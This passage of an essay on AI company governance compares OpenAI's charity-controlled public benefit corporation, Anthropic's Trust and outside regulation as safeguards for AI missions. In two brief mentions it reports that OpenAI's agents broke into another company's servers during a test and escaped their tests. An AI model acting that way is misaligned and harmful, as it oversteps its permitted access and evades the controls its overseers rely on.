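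The argument starts from the belief that an organization can't do much to shape AGI unless it builds leading models itself. That takes more money than donors will give, and the investors who have it want ordinary shares. To illustrate the cost, OpenAI's lawyers later told California's attorney general that GPT-3 took more than 17,000 times as much computing power as GPT-1, released two years earlier. They warned that if OpenAI fell behind, AGI could end up with companies that had no charitable mission.

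OpenAI also presented the charity's planned projects as a gain, because under the old structure it couldn't easily do more than control the business.

The plan would have given investors ordinary stock and taken away the charity's power over the board, two changes that OpenAI could make separately. Not For Private Gain noted in April 2025 that OpenAI hadn't explained why the first required the second. A few weeks later OpenAI (2025) announced that the charity would keep control of the new PBC. Investors stayed after the announcement. Obsolete reported that the Japanese investment group SoftBank approved the remaining $22.5 billion of its investment around the time the recapitalization closed, and in March 2026 investors valued the company at $852 billion.

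So OpenAI didn't have to end the charity's control to raise money. But investors got rid of the caps on their profits, and on most issues directors may now weigh investors' interests against the mission. Nobody knows how much investors would have put in under the old terms. Luigi Zingales, quoted by Obsolete, thought the caps hardly constrained fundraising because they allowed investors 100 times their money. That figure is too high for later investors. Microsoft's target in January 2023 was about seven times its money.

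OpenAI also argued in December 2024 that its structure didn't let the board "directly consider" the interests of the people financing the mission. Not For Private Gain replied that directors could already consider investors and employees whenever doing so helped the mission. A board that knows it must raise money has good reason to treat investors well. The change would only add permission to favor them at the mission's expense.

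The campaign also questioned whether humanity would be better off if OpenAI reached AGI before its competitors. Its reasons for doubt included reports of shortened safety testing and a broken promise to give 20 percent of OpenAI's computing power to a safety team. If the aim was for an American company to beat a Chinese one, the charity could lend its researchers and computers to another American developer. OpenAI's best answer is in its Charter, which argues that an organization needs to be at the cutting edge to influence AGI's effects. A charity that refused every concession to investors might keep full control of a company that had fallen too far behind to have that influence.

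### Guardians who answer to no owner

The other argument for replacement is that stockholders at least have a reason to watch the board, while the mission guardians Fried and Reiter criticize answer to no owner. Fried told Fortune that the OpenAI Foundation's directors are no more constrained than those who fired Altman in 2023. He doesn't expect them to do anything reckless soon, but thinks people should judge such an arrangement over decades rather than by its current directors.

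A PBC without a charity or trust would solve that problem, because its stockholders could remove directors who wasted money on a badly chosen cause. But they are poor judges of how much to spend on a good cause, because delaying a model costs them money and mostly benefits other people.

A charity's directors also answer to attorneys general. Todor Markov, a former OpenAI employee whom Obsolete cites, pointed out that the directors' duty to the mission gives attorneys general a continuing way to intervene. They can act against disloyalty or neglect, but a judge is unlikely to remove directors for honest decisions that turn out badly. This oversight therefore doesn't resolve Fried and Reiter's concern about incompetent guardians.

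The events of November 2023 are weaker evidence for the PBC than they first seem. Employees and Microsoft could have put the same pressure on a PBC's board, and stockholders could also have voted its directors out. A PBC might have avoided the crisis only because its directors would have been less likely to fire a chief executive investors liked.

The Not For Private Gain campaign worries that the Foundation will sacrifice too little profit, whereas Fried and Reiter worry that guardians will sacrifice too much. In November 2025, the campaign wrote that if most of the charity's directors were really loyal to the company, their control would mainly protect them from large stockholders such as Microsoft. Both see a weakness in how hard it is to remove the people in charge.

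### A duty the public can't enforce

Not For Private Gain's main argument against replacement concerns enforcement. Its May 2025 letter called a PBC's obligation to its public benefit "toothless in practice." Michael Dorff, one of that letter's five signers, wrote a book encouraging companies to become PBCs. Signers of the April 2025 letter included the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart, Joseph Stiglitz and Geoffrey Hinton.

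The May letter compared OpenAI's existing structure with what a PBC would provide by default. At the time, the charity managed the for-profit arm directly under an operating agreement that put the mission first, so an attorney general who supervised the charity could also question how it ran the business.

A charity with a majority of a PBC's votes can elect and remove directors but doesn't run the company. Not For Private Gain quotes the Delaware Supreme Court's view that majority voting power "does not in itself place a shareholder in a position of active control." As the charity's power over the company shrinks, so does the attorney general's. Everyone else has to rely on large stockholders to enforce the PBC's mission, and the letter says there was no known reported case in which any had done so.

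Directors of a PBC can lawfully decide against its mission after weighing it. OpenAI therefore overstates what the form requires when it says that a PBC, unlike a conventional corporation, "is required to advance its stated mission."

The May letter also described how a PBC might do the charity's work. The company would write a primary duty to the mission into its certificate, then either give the charity stronger powers or set up another enforcement system at least as independent and robust as the attorneys general. The second option wouldn't require a charity.

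Nobody has built such a system. Anthropic's Trust comes closest, but its trustees don't have to put the mission first. They can replace some directors but apparently can't sue them for failing to balance profit with the public benefit, because the Trust's single share is far below the minimum stake that section 367 requires for such a suit.

The attorneys general secured part of what the letter asked for, since OpenAI's mission-only rule covers only safety and security. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Pentagon Standoff Shows Why AI Company Design Matters* argues that the new design gives OpenAI more freedom to pursue profit, even though the Foundation appoints the whole board. Not For Private Gain believes OpenAI kept most of its ability to develop AGI safely but lost some of the guardrails against developing it unsafely.

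Andrew Muchin Goldblatt of UCLA makes a further criticism in *The Inverted Benefit Corporation*, a 2026 paper whose abstract appears on LexBlog. Goldblatt argues that Delaware designed the PBC for businesses that wanted to add a public purpose, whereas OpenAI was a mission-driven organization that used the form to legitimize profit. Goldblatt thinks the resulting structure creates real friction "but fires on the wrong triggers." The Hugging Face incident fits that description because OpenAI needs the Foundation's consent to sell the company or rewrite its mission, but the incident occurred when OpenAI's agents broke into another company's servers during a test that employees had allowed to continue.

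One limit of the letters' argument is that the attorneys general had full authority over the charity from 2019 to 2025 but used it forcefully only when OpenAI needed their cooperation for a deal. Obsolete cites the scandals of those years as evidence that corporate governance alone isn't enough, and regards the approval of the recapitalization as a political decision by elected officials. OpenAI had signed deals worth up to $1.5 trillion, and its executives had reportedly told the Wall Street Journal that the company might leave California. Even so, oversight by an attorney general who may choose not to act is more than a PBC alone provides.

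The campaign also doesn't claim that a commercial company could never build AGI responsibly. In a note to the April letter, Not For Private Gain explained that OpenAI had committed to a higher standard and benefited from its charitable status. Donors who believed in its mission had given it $130.5 million. The objection to dropping those safeguards is therefore much stronger for OpenAI than for a company like Anthropic, which had investors from the start and never made donors that promise.

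### Does the market always win?

Maroussia Lévesque doubts that any of these structures makes much difference. The AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, published Lévesque's *Public Good or Private Gain?* on November 19, 2026. Lévesque compares Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, which all claim to serve humanity, and checks each company's conduct against its structure. OpenAI has changed form twice, so Lévesque can also compare it over time.

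Lévesque attributes this to the high cost of building AI, which forces companies to keep raising funds. Lévesque doubts that companies under such pressure will put humanity first when it would hurt their finances. OpenAI lost $1.34 for every dollar of revenue in 2024. Anthropic had an operating loss of $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026.

Lévesque (2026) wrote in *Coming Soon*, an announcement of the study, that corporate structure alone doesn't force AI companies to live up to their missions. OpenAI's history supports this well. Its charity had full legal control and still couldn't keep Altman out, and investors got the profit caps removed. The study's introduction makes the stronger claim that the companies resolve "any tensions in favor of financial interest."

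Three companies in one industry can't establish that. They differ in age, products and funding as well as legal form, and Google makes the explanation harder to test. It depends less on outside investors than the other two because it can pay for much of its AI work from advertising profits, but its directors also have the clearest duty to stockholders. If all three companies behave alike, the cause might be fundraising pressure at two of them and ordinary corporate duties at the third.

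There are also two possible counterexamples. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra shortly before its planned release. Anthropic asked the Pentagon for assurances that the military wouldn't use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). A company that always put money first would probably have dropped the request.

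Both decisions may also have protected the companies' reputations and helped them keep safety-minded staff, so a skeptic could say they served the market. But if any commercial benefit is enough to count caution as serving the market, no evidence could contradict that claim. A fairer test would be whether the trustees or the charity brought about decisions that cost a company a lot of money it was unlikely to recover. Outsiders rarely have enough information to tell.

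The *Harvard Law Review*'s 2025 survey, *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law*, was more cautious. It concluded that OpenAI "may already have drifted substantially" from its commitments, but that Anthropic's ability to keep to its mission remained to be seen. Anthropic had no public stockholders at the time and has had them for less than a month.

### What a stock market listing gives critics

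Lévesque expects stock market listings to weaken the companies' incentives to put the mission first, but also to give critics new tools. These include shareholder activism and securities law, which requires listed companies to disclose more and to be truthful with investors.

Securities law could matter because a claim for misleading investors doesn't depend on the balancing duty or the minimum stake in section 367. Suppose a listed AI company assured investors that it never released models that had failed its safety tests, then released one. If the share price fell when the truth came out, investors who had relied on the assurance might recover their losses. The public would benefit indirectly, since the company would have a financial reason to keep its word.

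But the company could also protect itself by promising less. Anthropic has already warned buyers of its stock that it may put its mission ahead of their returns, and a company could just as easily warn them that it may not put its mission first. And the compensation would go to investors rather than to the people an unsafe model had harmed.

Activist stockholders can ask awkward questions and attract publicity, but they can't outvote Anthropic's founders or choose OpenAI's directors. They may also want higher profits, as the activists who bought into Etsy did.

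### The case for regulating every company

Some critics think PBC status does harm by making outside rules seem unnecessary. Basis Point Insight's *AI's Corporate Shell Game Must End* calls it a successful form of "ethics-washing" and uses Musk's company xAI as its example. But xAI had given up the status by May 2024, so the example is weak evidence of how PBCs behave. OpenAI's lawyers also mistakenly described xAI as a PBC to California's attorney general in May 2025.

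The strongest reason for regulation is that one company's restraint may achieve little if its competitors do not do the same. On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for independent evaluators inside AI companies, a common standards body and an international agreement that includes China. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, expressed support, according to Links' *The silent bomb*. They run companies with different structures, and none suggested a better charter would be enough. President Trump called the warnings a "hoax."

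A law can also bind a company that never promised anything. The attorneys general could impose conditions on OpenAI because a charity controlled it, and the law firm Benesch considers that approach unlikely to work elsewhere (*If You Run, I Will Chase*). For other companies, they can use consumer protection, civil rights and privacy laws, and can demand documents and testimony (Mondaq's *Where AI Regulation Stands Today Part 2*). In 2024, for example, Texas used its ordinary deceptive trade practices law to investigate an AI health care company for misleading claims about its product.

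General laws of this kind mostly work after something has gone wrong. Sanders (2026), in *States are the Stewards of the People’s Trust in AI*, wants states to set rules in advance, as they have for buildings, household chemicals and the electrical grid. An inspector can refuse to approve an unsafe building without proving that the developer's directors were disloyal. An AI regulator with similar authority could block the release of the water-system model under all four structures, whatever the directors' motives.

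Other proposals would use the law to change the companies themselves. Fan and Nguyen would amend corporate law to require safety committees on the boards of AI startups. ImpactAlpha's *Musk plays savior, Andreessen goes Marxist* suggests making every AI company a benefit corporation, perhaps with a trust that must vote its shares in the public interest. Requirements like these would stop companies from dropping their safeguards when investors objected. But OpenAI already has a safety committee, and its agents still escaped their tests.

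Obsolete has proposed instead that OpenAI's nonprofit become fully independent, with $150 billion and a mission to lobby for binding rules on advanced AI everywhere. The nonprofit would give up its power over OpenAI for a chance to influence every AI company. Not For Private Gain argues that money can no longer buy as much influence over AGI as the charity already has. Which is right depends largely on whether governments would pass such rules, and the president's response in September wasn't encouraging.

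Regulation also has weaknesses. Legislatures move slowly, companies lobby them, and officials usually know less about a new model than the people who built it. Congress or the courts might also stop states from regulating AI. In 2023 Anthropic said it was changing its governance partly because AI was advancing faster than the laws and social norms that restrain other industries. By that reasoning, a trust or a charity is most useful before good rules exist.

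A company's structure can also affect which regulations it supports. In April 2025 Not For Private Gain accused OpenAI of endorsing regulation in public while lobbying against it in private. Anthropic's directors can certainly consider a safety bill's cost to stockholders when deciding whether to oppose it, and OpenAI Group's probably can too, because the mission-only rule doesn't mention lobbying.
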